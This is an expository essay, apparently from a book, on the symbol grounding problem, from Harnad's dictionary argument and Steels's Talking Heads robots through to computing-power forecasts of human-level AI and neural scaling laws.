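He explains it with a dictionary. Suppose you want to learn Chinese and have only a dictionary that defines Chinese words using other Chinese words. You look up a word, then the words in its definition, and so on. If the dictionary has 50,000 entries and defines every word it uses, you must return to an entry you have already read by your 50,001st look-up at the latest. However long you continue, the definitions will lead you only to other Chinese words and never to the things they refer to, such as a horse.

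Someone who already speaks another language might break out of the circle, as people have done with ancient scripts. They use word frequencies and guesses about the writers' likely subjects, and match the results to a world they already know. In Harnad's harder version, you must learn Chinese this way as your first language. You then have nothing to match the words to, and he thinks the task is impossible. In a footnote that anticipates later arguments about language models, he adds that the whole of Chinese literature, with every computer program included, would not help.

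The dictionary argument shows only that if any words have a meaning of their own, some of them must get it from something other than definitions. It does not show that a machine without such meaning would give bad answers. Harnad says in another footnote that grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for people who model the mind. If symbol systems alone could perform every task that AI researchers cared about, nobody would have reason to demand that the symbols mean something to the machine.

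Harnad suspected that they couldn't. He pointed to a familiar failure, in which a program describes a scene and answers sensible questions about it, but fails to infer that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. A programmer can add a rule about telephones, but Harnad thought there would always be another gap because the program's knowledge was ungrounded.

Bar-Hillel had attributed similar failures to missing facts, and Dreyfus had attributed them to a missing sense of what is relevant. Neither explanation requires a theory of grounding. A good language model trained only on text will now output that the telephone is still in the room. Either text gave the model some kind of grounding, or a lack of grounding did not cause that type of error.

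### From icons to zebras

The usual answer to Harnad's question was to connect the symbols to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought finding that way was nearly the whole problem. His own proposal has three stages.

It begins with *iconic representations*, or icons, which are internal copies of the shapes that objects cast on the retina. To compare two horses, the system lays one icon over the other and measures how badly they match. This shows whether two animals differ, and by how much, but not what either one is, because there are too many icons and they blend into one another. For example, a side view of a horse may match a side view of a mule better than it matches a front view of the same horse.

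The system therefore needs *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that separate horses from whatever might be confused with them. Harnad proposed using a neural network to learn these. The network receives an icon, produces a name and learns from feedback on whether the name was right. If it has been shown only horses and giraffes, the length of the neck is enough to tell them apart. Once donkeys are added, another feature is needed, perhaps the ears. The features are provisional because they depend on which alternatives the network has been shown.

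Harnad did not think that "horse" has any meaning for such a network. The network reliably produces a name when a horse is there, but it cannot yet form the statement "This is a horse", because nothing in it functions as "this" or "is". To form statements, it needs *symbolic representations*, in which the names combine into descriptions according to rules.

Harnad's example is "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". Suppose a system has learned to recognise horses and, separately, stripes, but has never seen a zebra. A brown horse sets off only the horse detector, and a tiger sets off only the stripe detector. A zebra sets off both, so the system can name it at first sight. Harnad says "zebra" inherits its grounding from the two words that define it. The Chinese dictionary entry for "zebra" amounts to "striped horse", which is all this system needs, though it was useless to the learner with only a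 dictionary.

Nobody could reinterpret Harnad's "horse" as "crate", because horses set off the detector, whereas SHRDLU's list of blocks could equally well have described crates. The rules still operate on the shapes of the symbols, but the link to the senses limits what the symbols can stand for.

The zebra is also a very easy example, yet even here a usable definition has to specify that the stripes belong to the animal's coat, because a brown horse in a striped blanket would otherwise pass the test. Harnad allows for logical words such as "not" and "all", and says that combining symbols can then generate the rest of the language. That is a large claim for words such as "debt" or "although", and he does not work through any of them.

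Harnad also assumes that the needed features exist. Critics drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of the word "game" to argue that the members of many categories have no feature in common. Harnad replied that people do sort things reliably, so the features must be in the sensory input, and nobody had yet looked for them properly. For visible objects, later work has mostly supported him, since neural networks have learned from labelled photographs to recognise many kinds of object. A network can recognise horses from a combination of features that works well enough, even if no single feature is shared by every horse.

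It is harder to say what makes a detector's output refer to horses. Suppose the network also says "horse" when it sees a mule in poor light. This seems like a mistake, but perhaps "horse" in this network means "horse or badly lit mule". Harnad discusses a related case from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which everything people have so far called "gold" turns out to be fool's gold. Harnad says "gold" would still be the right word for what they had been trying to pick out. That seems right for people, who can try to pick something out, but the network has only its feedback. If that feedback comes from a teacher who already knows the word "horse", some of the meaning is still borrowed from the teacher.

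### T2 and T3

Turing's test uses only text, so a machine could in principle pass it by manipulating symbols alone. Harnad therefore proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a robot would have to do everything that people can do, both in conversation and with real objects, without anyone being able to tell its performance from a person's, even over a lifetime. In these papers he abbreviated the two tests to TT and TTT, but he later called them T2 and T3, the names still in use. Harnad guessed that nobody would need a still stricter test that compared the machine with a person down to the neurons and molecules.

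Harnad prefers T3 partly because it blocks Searle's argument. Suppose Searle tries to show that a robot that can see doesn't really see, by doing everything it does without seeing anything himself. If he receives only the camera's output, he leaves out part of what the robot does, so the fact that he sees nothing proves nothing about the robot. Harnad says the systems reply would be correct in this case. If Searle looks at the objects himself, he does the camera's job, but then he sees them.

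This is a good answer to the version in which the room is inside the robot's head, but it also applies to very simple machines. A chess computer with a webcam has a part that Searle could not replace with symbol manipulation, and few people would say it can see. So the failure of this one argument against a machine is not evidence that the machine has a mind.

Harnad's other reason was that a machine probably couldn't pass T2 unless it had the abilities that T3 tests. He found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about the world "till doomsday" without ever having encountered any objects. Robert French goes further in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), arguing that only something with a human body and a human life could pass a strict text-only test. This would make it unnecessary to replace T2 with T3, and French concludes that Turing's test is already too hard to be a useful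 test of intelligence.

Language models with no body have since passed tests close to Turing's. The conversations were short, so the results don't refute French, who meant rigorous questioning, or Harnad, who meant a lifetime of it. But both thought conversation depends on bodily experience, and models without any converse much better than that view would suggest.

Larry Hauser's *Reaping the whirlwind* (1993) argues that Harnad's proposal is inconsistent, because Harnad cannot recommend T3 as a better test for minds while also holding that no behavioural test makes it even probable that something thinks. Harnad holds the second view because he believes that the only evidence of a mind is one's own private experience. He defends T3 by saying that we already use something like it with one another and have no grounds for being stricter with robots. This is an argument for fairness, and it does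 not answer Hauser's objection about evidence.

T3 has a more secure use as a target for theories. Many different mechanisms can imitate a small part of what people do, but fewer could do all of it, so success at a toy task is weak evidence of how people do it. A robot that passed T3 would also count as AGI under any definition based on ability, including the older ones that required physical skills. But its success would not show whether it had needed grounding. To learn that, researchers would have to compare machines with and without sensory links on tasks both can attempt. In 1990 there was little to compare, since by Harnad's own account neither symbolic programs nor neural networks had got much beyond toy tasks.

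## 1984–2016: attempts to build meaning into machines

### Cyc and the hand-written encyclopedia

In 1984 the American computer scientist Doug Lenat began to write the universal encyclopedia for machines that Bar-Hillel had dismissed as fantasy. He wanted his program, Cyc, to hold the knowledge that ordinary encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it, such as that a playpen is bigger than a toy box or that nobody can be in two cities at once. People would enter this knowledge by hand as facts and rules until the program had enough to learn the rest by reading. Cyc had about a million entries in 1994 and more than 20 million in 2017, according to published counts.

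Cyc's inference engine, a program that applies rules to facts, works out what follows from its entries. If Cyc holds the rule that no living person has a temperature above 50°C and the fact that the girl in bed 4 is alive, it can reject a reading of 385 and list the steps that led to the rejection. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) presents this as an advantage over language models, because a user can check even a long argument step by step and trace each fact to its origin. Lenat and Marcus also say Cyc reasons in real time in a much more expressive logic than symbolic programs normally use, though Lenat was describing his own system.

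Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never became able to teach itself. Almost forty years into the project, Lenat and Marcus proposed combining its approach with language models.

Cyc's entries are harder to reinterpret than SHRDLU's list of blocks. Its rules about temperatures differ from its rules about shoe sizes in thousands of ways, so the two are not interchangeable. But each of these differences is also just another entry. By Harnad's argument, although Cyc is very large and can draw conclusions, it is still like a Chinese dictionary for someone who knows no Chinese.

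### Brooks's robots without symbols

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that AI should have started with sensing and movement rather than abstract reasoning. The title of his 1990 paper "Elephants Don't Play Chess" makes the point that an animal can be intelligent without doing anything like what AI programs did. Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each of which connected sensors to motors fairly directly. A higher layer could override a lower one, but no layer kept a full description of the room.

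Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, gives an example of this style of control. The more infrared light an obstacle reflects onto a robot's right-hand sensor, the more slowly the left motor turns, so the robot veers away to the left. An older-style program would have used a rule containing the word "obstacle", but this one doesn't use the word, so nobody has to explain how it gets its meaning.

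The philosophers Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), reply that Brooks only postponed the problem, because a robot needs symbols to have even a very simple language, and the question of what they mean will then return. Symbols also matter for competence. In the hospital example, a robot without them might follow the warmth of the girl's forehead, but it could hardly report that her temperature was 38.5 °C at noon yesterday, because that temperature no longer affects any sensor.

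### Talking Heads, step by step

Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher working in Brussels and at Sony's laboratory in Paris, did want robots with symbols, but he wanted the robots to invent them. In his Talking Heads experiment of 1999, pairs of steerable cameras faced a white board with coloured shapes on it. The "agents" were programs that took turns controlling the cameras and travelled over the internet between sites in Paris, Brussels and Antwerp. They began with no categories and no words. Steels (2015), in *The Talking Heads experiment*, and Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, describe a game that goes like this:

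1. The system loads two agents into the cameras and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer. The speaker turns its camera until at least two clear objects are in view and transmits the direction to the hearer, which takes its own picture from about a metre away.
2. Each agent measures every object on several channels, such as horizontal position, vertical position and grey level, on a scale from 0 to 1.
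3. The speaker picks one object as the topic and looks for a category that fits it and nothing else in view. A category is a section of a channel, such as the lower half or the lowest quarter. If no category works, the agent creates a new one by dividing a section further.
4. The speaker sends the word with the highest score for that category. If it has none, it makes one up from random syllables.
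5. The hearer looks up the word, applies the category it finds and points its camera at the object that fits.
6. If this is the topic, both agents raise the score of the pairing of word and category that they used, and lower the scores of its rivals. If not, both lower the score of the pairing they used. The speaker then points at the topic, and the hearer stores a guess at what the word meant.

In one example, a board shows a triangle at 0.35 horizontally and 0.40 vertically, and a rectangle at 0.70 and 0.85. Both have a grey level of 0.33, so grey level can't distinguish them. The topic is the triangle. The agents prefer the channel on which the objects differ most, which here is the vertical one, with a gap of 0.45 compared with 0.35 horizontally. The speaker therefore uses "lower half". It has two words for this, "wabido" with a score of 0.6 and "bimaku" with 0.5, so it sends "wabido".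 The measurements are Steels's, but the word scores are invented.

The hearer links "wabido" to "left half" with a score of 0.5 and to "lower half" with a score of 0.4. It tries "left half", which also fits only the triangle, and points to the correct object. The game counts as a success, so each score changes by 0.1. The speaker's score for "wabido" rises to 0.7 and its score for "bimaku" falls to 0.4. The hearer's score for "left half" rises to 0.6 and its score for "lower half" falls to 0.3. These changes strengthen a misunderstanding, because the speaker and hearer attach different meanings to "wabido".

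A different board can correct this. If the topic is at the bottom right and the other object at the top left, the hearer will point to the wrong one, and the meaning "left half" will lose points. Similarly, the word "bozopite" for a long time meant either a large area or a large width. Big objects are usually wide as well, so the agents settled on large area only after they had met enough objects that were large in one sense and not the other.

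In the first run, which lasted about four months, just under 2,000 agents played 400,000 games. They produced 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but only about 100 words formed a stable core, and eight words for colours and positions accounted for about 80 per cent of use. "Wogglesplat" became the usual word for "left". Over the first 200,000 games, the success rate was mostly between 70 and 80 per cent, though it occasionally collapsed, for example when the lighting was bad. Pointing at random would succeed half the time with two objects on view and less often with more, so how good this rate is depends on how many objects were on the boards.

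Pointing was essential at the start. In a simulation with 20 agents and 10 meanings, Steels and colleagues first made pointing very unreliable, and no common language formed until they made it reliable. When they made it unreliable again, the agents still communicated successfully because their words were well enough established by then.

Human language could enter the experiment because members of the public could teach words to their agents over the internet. On the third full day, Steels noticed that "green" seemed to mean red in Paris and began teaching his own agents "rouge" instead. "Rouge" became one of the eight dominant words.

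Other researchers had machines learn an existing language from people. In 2002 Deb Roy and Alex Pentland of MIT published a system that learned from recordings of caregivers talking to babies during play, paired with camera images of the toys. Nobody transcribed the speech, so the system had to discover where words began and ended as well as what they named. It looked for stretches of sound that recurred together with similar shapes. It was better at finding real words and matching them to objects than a version that had only the sound. Many English words in running speech have no audible gap between them, so seeing a shoe helped the system find the word "shoe". This is one of the few cases from the period in which a link to the senses demonstrably improved performance on a task that a system without it could also attempt. However, the task was small, and the images helped the system find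 words, not reason about the objects they named.

### No borrowed meaning

Such systems raised the question of how much of the meaning came from the people who built them. Taddeo and Floridi proposed a strict test, the *zero semantical commitment condition*. Under this condition, a machine solves the symbol grounding problem only if nobody builds meanings into it beforehand or supplies them from outside. The machine may have sensors, motors, memory and learning algorithms, as long as none of these already contains meaning.

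Two philosophers reviewed eight proposals for building meaning into machines, including Harnad's, and concluded that all of them failed. They rejected Harnad's neural network because it gets the word "horse" from a trainer. A network that learns without a trainer still has built-in biases, and a person still has to check whether the groups it finds make sense. Another system, CLARION, used rewards and punishments to learn which actions were useful, but the programmer had decided what counted as a reward. A trainer taught the robot head Kismet the word "green" by showing it a green object and saying the word, which they considered not very different from uploading a lookup table.

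They assessed a guessing game that Paul Vogt had developed for robots after earlier work with Steels. The game is closely related to Talking Heads, which they did not assess. They objected that the game shows how robots come to share meanings but assumes that each robot already has some. In their view, adding more robots is like giving the Chinese dictionary to more people who know no Chinese. This comparison seems unfair, because the robots have cameras while the people have only the dictionary.

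Taddeo and Floridi's treatment of a proposal by Michael Rosenstein and Paul Cohen shows how strict their condition is. In one of the proposal's examples, a robot records its distance from an object at regular intervals, say 2,000 millimetres and then 2,015. It groups histories with similar curves, and these groups come to correspond to events such as a chase or an escape, without anyone labelling the examples. Taddeo and Floridi still judge that the proposal fails, because a programmer chose to plot distance against time. But a way of arranging sensor readings seems to be the kind of perceptual equipment that their condition allows, and if it counts as borrowed meaning, it is hard to think of equipment that wouldn't.

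Children would have trouble meeting the condition too, because they are born with biases that evolution gave them and learn "horse" from adults who know the word. Taddeo and Floridi answer that we may assume an innate talent for language and a community of speakers when we explain how a child learns, but not when we ask how a machine could come to have meanings at all. The distinction is reasonable if the question is where meaning originally came from. But it does not show that a taught meaning cannot become the learner's own, and for children it evidently does.

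In 2007 they offered their own solution, action-based semantics. A robot responds to its surroundings, for instance by turning at a wall, and a second part of the robot attaches a symbol to the internal state that goes with the turn. That state is the symbol's first meaning, and the process involves no trainer or goal. One critic has since argued that the proposal breaks their own condition. A more basic difficulty is that a symbol for the robot's own turning state is not yet about the wall.

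### Had Steels solved it?

Steels announced in 2008 that the problem was solved, but he agreed with his critics on more points than his title suggests. He pointed out that Shakey, the robot whose abilities Life magazine had exaggerated, could already carry out a command such as going to the next room and approaching the big pyramid. He did not count this as a solution, because Shakey's designers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" meant and programmed it in. He thought Roy's work very impressive but rejected it as a solution too, because people had chosen the examples and supplied the language.

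Steels's own evidence was a later game in which 20 agents learned to name colour samples. The agents started with no words or colour categories and were taught none, but they eventually succeeded almost every time. Steels used "solved" to mean that researchers now knew enough to build groups of robots that would invent symbols grounded in their interactions with the world and one another. He limited the claim to words whose use can be decided by a perceptual test, which excludes "serendipity" and, as he says, "holy water".

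Steels is right about the engineering. The program did not contain the agents' colour categories or words, and what these referred to depended on what was on the table. For "red" and "left", the robots had the link Harnad had asked for between symbols and objects, one that did not pass through a human interpreter.

Taddeo and Floridi are right that the designers had supplied a great deal. Steels and colleagues list much of it for Talking Heads: the rules of the game, a willingness to cooperate, identical sensors, similar ways of forming categories, and error-free transmission of words. The programmers also decided what counted as success in the colour game. None of this gives the robots a meaning for any particular word, but it raises the question of why anything should matter to them. Steels writes that something is meaningful if it is important in some way, such as for survival or for keeping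 a job. When the neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller asked him what the agents gained from agreeing on their words, Steels answered that otherwise their communication would fail. The agents had no other use for communication, so by Steels's own definition their words had little meaning.

The dispute is therefore partly about what "solved" should require. If a solution requires sensory links and categories that the machine developed itself, Steels had one for a few simple words. If it requires that the machine get none of its meaning from its makers, nobody had one, and perhaps nobody could. If it requires understanding in Searle's sense, the experiments were not evidence either way. They do count against the hope, which readers might take from Harnad's 1990 paper, that grounding would bring general competence. The Talking Heads had sensorimotor grounding but could talk only about the position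 and colour of shapes on a board.

### How many words need grounding?

People learn most words from other words, so a hundred stable words may be closer to a whole language than they seem. In Harnad's example, someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from those two words. His group later calculated the smallest number of words a learner would have to know to learn all the others from a dictionary. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014; published in a journal in 2016) treats a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines.

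A tiny invented dictionary shows the method:

- dark: not light
- light: not dark
- day: time when it is light
- night: time when it is dark
- time: days and nights
- midnight: the darkest time of night

The study ignores grammatical words such as "not" and "when". A learner who knows none of the six remaining words can't get started, since "dark" and "light" are defined by each other. But if she knows "dark" and "time", she can work out "light", then "day" and "night", and finally "midnight". She needs to know at least two words to begin with, and "light" and "time" would work equally well.

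Such a set is called a *grounding set*. Every word outside it has a definition that uses only words in the set or words the learner can already define from it. The set must therefore contain at least one word from every circle of definitions. To narrow the search, the researchers repeatedly removed words that define no others, such as "midnight", and called what remained the kernel. Even then, finding the smallest grounding set is very hard for a large dictionary, because no known method is fast in all cases.

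| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The figures for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the minimum. In all four dictionaries, about 1.5 per cent of the words or slightly less would be enough. The publishers of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries had tried to define everything with 2,000 common words and had not quite kept to that limit, so a set of 373 is surprisingly small.

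These numbers are approximate because Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the most common meaning of each word and ignored word order. They also say that learning all the other words from definitions would be possible in principle, though not necessarily in practice. A definition may be enough to let you recognise a zebra, but it will not tell you exactly which colour ochre is.

The smallest set is also not always the easiest to ground. In the toy dictionary it has to include "time", which nobody can point to. A learner could start from "dark", "day" and "night" instead, though that means grounding three words instead of two. The real grounding sets also mix more and less concrete words. Kernel words tend to be more frequent than the rest, and people tend to learn them younger, but the differences are modest.

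The calculation also assumes a learner who can use a definition, which was what the robots of this period did worst. Cangelosi's review of the field, *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, concluded that the step most in need of research was getting from words tied directly to things to words related to other words. Language models, by contrast, handle relations among words very well, but if Harnad is right, a model trained only on text lacks even the few hundred direct links between words and things on which all the other words depend.

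## 1988–2024: the argument from computing power and its critics

While Steels and others tried to give robots words of their own, another group of researchers was forecasting human-level AI without mentioning meaning at all. They asked how much computing a brain does and when machines would do as much. Their argument has three premises:

1. The human brain does its work with a finite amount of computation.
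2. Machines will be able to do that much computation at an affordable price.
3. Once they can, people will find methods that turn the computing power into human-level ability.

If all three premises are true, human-level machines are coming, and the date depends largely on the price of computing. The forecasters spent most of their effort on the first two premises, which they could address with arithmetic. But if general competence requires grounding, the methods in premise 3 would have to supply it, and we can't find out whether they will by counting neurons.

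### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, came to the subject through a disagreement with his adviser, John McCarthy. McCarthy thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly said would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his work on computer vision in the early 1970s convinced him that existing computers were not fast enough, because the mainframe he used was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time.

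In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) bases his estimate of the computing power needed to match a whole brain on the retina, because engineers had already programmed computers to do what it does. The retina signals edges and movement in about a million patches of the image, roughly ten times a second. A robot-vision program took about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or one billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimates that matching it would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second.

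The result of that last multiplication depends heavily on whether one compares neuron counts or volumes. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. With the neuron counts in the 1998 chapter, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, the factor would be 1,000 and the answer one trillion. Moravec also warned that he had assumed very efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons. His figure works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one.

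Moravec also changed his estimate of when enough computing power would be available. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale effort could provide a trillion operations per second in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s, he was hoping for a suitable supercomputer in 20 years. In *Mind Children* he gave up on special projects and predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10 trillion operations per second by 2020 or 2030. He later changed this to 100 trillion in a $1,000 machine by about 2030.

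### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil used a larger figure for the brain, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and a steeper curve for computers. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he fitted a formula to twentieth-century machines. It gives the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year as 10 raised to the power (6 × 3.4ᶜ − 11), where c is the number of centuries since 1900. For 2023, c is 1.23 and the exponent is about 16, so $1,000 should have bought as much computing power as one human brain.

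The growth rate in this formula rises over time. Kurzweil derived the formula by assuming that computing power is proportional to our knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions give ordinary exponential growth, and the growth rate rises if spending on computing also grows exponentially. The mathematics is simple and correct, but the assumption about knowledge roughly held for only a few decades, which is not enough to establish it as a law.

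Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029 and that the Singularity, his term for a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability, would come in 2045. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about AI forecasts, reconstructs the reasoning behind the 2045 date in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. By the mid-2040s, on this projection, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's figure for all human brains together. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, each year's new machines have a billion times that capacity. AI Impacts points out that the calculation gives no reason to set the threshold at a billion times human capacity. By the same reasoning, machines match all human brains together in the early 2030s, but Kurzweil does not count that as the Singularity.

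Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". For the software, he relied on reverse-engineering the brain, since scanning tools were doubling their resolution every year. AI Impacts notes that he never compared the pace of this research with that of the hardware, so his argument gives no reason to expect the two to arrive together. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he doubled his estimate of the brain's computing power, yet gave an earlier date of about 2020 for a $1,000 computer to match it. He still expected people to have largely mastered the software by 2029. In a Science Friday radio interview about his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he kept both 2029 and 2045, though he thought the 2029 milestone would probably come early.

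### Carlsmith's range and the hardware that arrived

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and reviewed the estimates on behalf of Open Philanthropy. He gave most weight to an estimate based on the number of spikes, the electrical signals that neurons send one another across connections called synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each spike gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought the computation needed for learning would probably fall within the same range and that the brain's other forms of signalling would add little.

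Carlsmith also faulted Moravec's starting point, because the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It can anticipate movement, signal that an expected stimulus is missing and adapt to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from these networks gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations per second for the whole brain. He treated these numbers as weak evidence, because such networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

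He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He was estimating a sufficient amount, not the minimum. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river but not whether fewer would do.

Real hardware has outpaced Moravec's 1988 forecast but fallen short of Kurzweil's. Nvidia's V100 chip, released in 2017 at about $10,000, could do up to 10¹⁴ operations per second, ten times what Moravec had expected for that price by 2020 or 2030. The RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2022 for $1,599, does about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second. Per dollar, that is about 200 times less than Kurzweil had forecast for 2023. At the lower precision that neural networks usually use, the gap is still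 about a hundredfold. Nvidia's more expensive H100, also from 2022, reaches about 10¹⁵ operations per second at low precision, so one chip meets Carlsmith's central estimate.

Premise 2 has therefore come true unless the brain's computing requirement is near the top of the estimates. But in 2017 there was no human-level program to run on a V100. McCarthy was right that hardware alone would not be enough, but less right about the Einsteins. The methods that worked best replaced much of the missing theory with training, which takes far more computation than running the finished program.

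### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, therefore asked how much computation it would take to *train* a transformative model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This standard measures impact, so it is not quite the same as AGI. In a draft report, Cotra made several rough guesses based on biology, called them anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, published a guide to the report.

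| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a brain does in growing up, to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
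| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much as all our ancestors' nervous systems did | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

The horizon is the amount of experience a system needs to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a clinical trial, and a longer horizon means that training takes far more computation. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

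The evolution anchor multiplies the computing power of 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each roughly equal to a nematode worm, by a billion years. The simpler lifetime anchor counts the operations a brain performs in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second, that would be about 10²⁴. Google's language model PaLM, from 2022, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in training and clearly lacked an adult's full abilities. Cotra had allowed for such inefficiency by setting the anchor's median at 10²⁸, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

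She assumed that the cost of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. These assumptions gave a chance of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her best-guess median as 2050, with 2040 on aggressive assumptions and 2090 on conservative ones.

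In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from about 15 to about 35 per cent. She had decided that a system able to automate AI research might be transformative by itself, and that this would be easier to achieve than automating science in general. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

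According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog, the larger error was in the growth of *effective computing*, the raw amount of computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The model had implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, but the observed figure was about 10.7-fold, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra had assumed. She had written that she'd done very little research on that assumption. A billionfold increase takes about 16 years at the slower rate and less than nine at the faster one. The brain estimates that filled so much of her report mattered far less. Dropping every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast date.

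A later version of the model, using the observed growth rates, gives AGI in 2030. Correcting a model with hindsight does not test it, and the new date, like the old one, assumes that a large enough trained network will be sufficient for AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had objected to the whole method because of this assumption, and he expected some new kind of system to make the calculation irrelevant. As of 2026 no such system has appeared, and Cotra's bet on larger networks has done well so far.

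### Scaling laws

The evidence for that bet came from measurements of language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and measured their *loss*, the average −log *p* penalty per token. The loss fell smoothly as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of text or the computation, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The curves are power laws, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the result by a fixed factor. For parameters the exponent was about −0.076, so doubling a model's size cut its loss by about 5 per cent.

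Developers wanted to know how to divide their computation between model size and training data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues' figures imply that model size should grow as computation to the power 0.73 and data as computation to the power 0.27. Someone with ten times the computation should therefore build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models at DeepMind, they concluded that size and data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the computation. Their rule comes to about 20 training tokens per parameter.

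They fitted a formula with three terms:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added when the model is too small, and the third is the loss added when there is too little training text. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

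DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same computation to train a new model, Chinchilla, with only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The smaller model should perform better because Gopher was trained on too little text for its size, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher in their tests.

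The exact values are less reliable than they look. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed part of the data and found that the published formula fitted it badly. With their corrected constants, the two losses are about 2.00 and 1.97, so Chinchilla's lead is about half as large. The corrected formula still supports increasing size and data equally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local empirical models, because their slopes can change between settings and no theorem guarantees that a given curve will continue.

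A falling loss also has no simple relation to understanding. By the original formula, Gopher typically assigned the correct next token a probability of about 13.6 per cent, and Chinchilla 14.4 per cent. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and professional subjects, which was more than seven percentage points above Gopher. The formula predicts the difference in probability but not the difference in exam scores. The loss is an average over every token, so a model can reduce it by learning where commas go as well as by learning that 38.5 °C is a fever.

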